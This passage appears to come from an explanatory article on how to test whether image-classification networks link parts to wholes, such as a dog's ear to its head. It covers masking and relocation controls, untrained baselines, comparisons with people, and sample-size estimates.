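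Silencing a signal can also have little effect because another signal produces the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which two signals, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either signal is on. Silencing just one of them changes nothing, because the other is enough. But switching A on when the input is off turns the output on, so A does have an effect.

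The equivalent test for ears is to take an ear signal from another photograph, add it to a head without a visible ear, and see whether the head score rises. The researcher can also repeat the masking on photographs where the eyes or snout are in shadow, since the ear should matter more as a backup there.

### Moving the ear

To test whether the network responds to how the head and ear are arranged, a researcher can cut the ear out of a picture, fill the gap with fur and paste the ear under the jaw. The researcher also makes two control pictures. In the first, the ear goes back where it was, which shows how much the cutting and pasting alone affect the result. In the second, the ear moves the same distance but stays somewhere an ear could be, such as further along the top of the head.

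Suppose the head score is 100 for the original photograph, 96 with the ear cut out and pasted back in place, 95 with the ear elsewhere on top of the head, and 88 with the ear under the jaw. Editing accounts for 4 points of the 12-point drop, and moving the ear accounts for about 1 more. The remaining 7 points are evidence that the head signal depends on the ear being in an expected place. If the score were also 95 with the ear under the jaw, the network would be responding to the change, but no more strongly when the ear was in the wrong place.

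This test also needs untrained copies of the network for comparison. Baek and colleagues found that the face units in their untrained AlexNets responded more strongly to whole faces than to faces with their pieces scrambled. Since a preference for a normal layout can arise without training, only a larger preference in the trained network would suggest that it learned where ears belong.

### Showing people the same pictures

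People should see exactly the pictures that the network processed, including the controls, in random order and each for the same short time. Their task matters too, because most people would probably answer yes to "is there a head?" whether or not the ear was covered. A network whose head score falls by only 1 point more when the ear is covered than when the cheek is covered might therefore be behaving much as people do.

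A second task, in which people rate how complete or normal the animal looks, should show more clearly that they expect a head to have ears. An ImageNet network has no output for such ratings. The researcher could train a probe to tell normal heads from heads with missing or misplaced ears, using pictures with harmless edits as normal examples so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the editing. This probe needs the same baselines as the ear probe.

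Biscione and colleagues left human responses out of their toolbox. They warn against relying on a single set of responses for each experiment, partly because researchers may compete to fit that set instead of designing harder tests. Running the comparison with new people and new photographs would reduce that risk.

### What each result allows

The table assumes that each step uses the controls described above.

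| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The ear probe does no better than on untrained copies | There is no evidence that training produced an ear signal in this layer. |
| The ear signal passes, but the head signal is no more common with it than without it | The network has an ear signal, with no sign of a link to heads. |
| Ear and collar both go with the head signal | The signals occur together, but this doesn't single out the part. |
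| Masking the ear does no more than masking an equal patch | There is little sign of dependence, unless other signals replace the ear's. |
| Masking the ear does more than masking an equal patch, and so does masking the collar | The head signal depends on the ear, but also on something that isn't a part. |
| Masking the ear has an extra effect, and moving it to a wrong place has none | The head signal depends on whether the ear is there, with no sign that its place matters. |
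| Masking the ear has an extra effect, and so does moving it to a wrong place | The head signal depends on the ear and on its arrangement. |
| The same changes also affect people's answers in similar proportions | For this relation, the network behaves like people on these pictures. |

The invented network's results match the third and fourth rows. The ear may contribute nothing to the head signal, or it may serve as a backup. Adding the ear signal and testing the shadowed photographs could reveal a backup role.

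The table leaves out written rules, such as the body-part rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tested, because a network can satisfy them with almost any of these patterns.

### From one network to a general claim

The number of photographs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the difference between masking the ear and masking the cheek varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of d points at the usual threshold, the researcher needs about

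(2.8 × 10 / d)²

photographs. That is roughly 90 for a difference of 3 points, but nearly 800 for the 1-point difference in the example. Separating overlapping concepts can take more. In Rane and colleagues' simulations, ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 test images, while the closest rival needed about 5,000 to match it at one layer. Most of the ready-made sets in Biscione and colleagues' toolbox have around 5,000 images per condition.

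Even 5,000 photographs of dogs' heads would support a claim about only one relation. To support a claim about part relations in general, the researcher should draw relations at random from a long list of pairs such as wheel and bicycle or beak and bird. If all n relations drawn pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least a share q of the whole list would pass, where qⁿ = 0.05. This share is 74 per cent for 10 relations and 90 per cent for 30. Choosing the most familiar relations would invalidate the calculation, because networks may learn those best.

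The same reasoning applies to networks. If five randomly chosen networks all pass, the lower limit is only 55 per cent, and five networks from one family with the same training data provide less evidence than five independent ones. Different random starting weights can also change the results. Rane and colleagues used 90 trained networks in their simulations, with three random starts for each combination of six task versions and five architectures.

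A reasonable minimum for a claim about ImageNet ConvNets might be 30 relations, 800 photographs for each, and 15 networks (five architectures with three random starts each). Testing every network on the original and five edited versions of each photograph would take about 2.2 million runs, which is not much computing by current standards. Outlining the parts in the 24,000 photographs would take longer, roughly 1,900 hours at the pace of the PartImageNet++ annotators.
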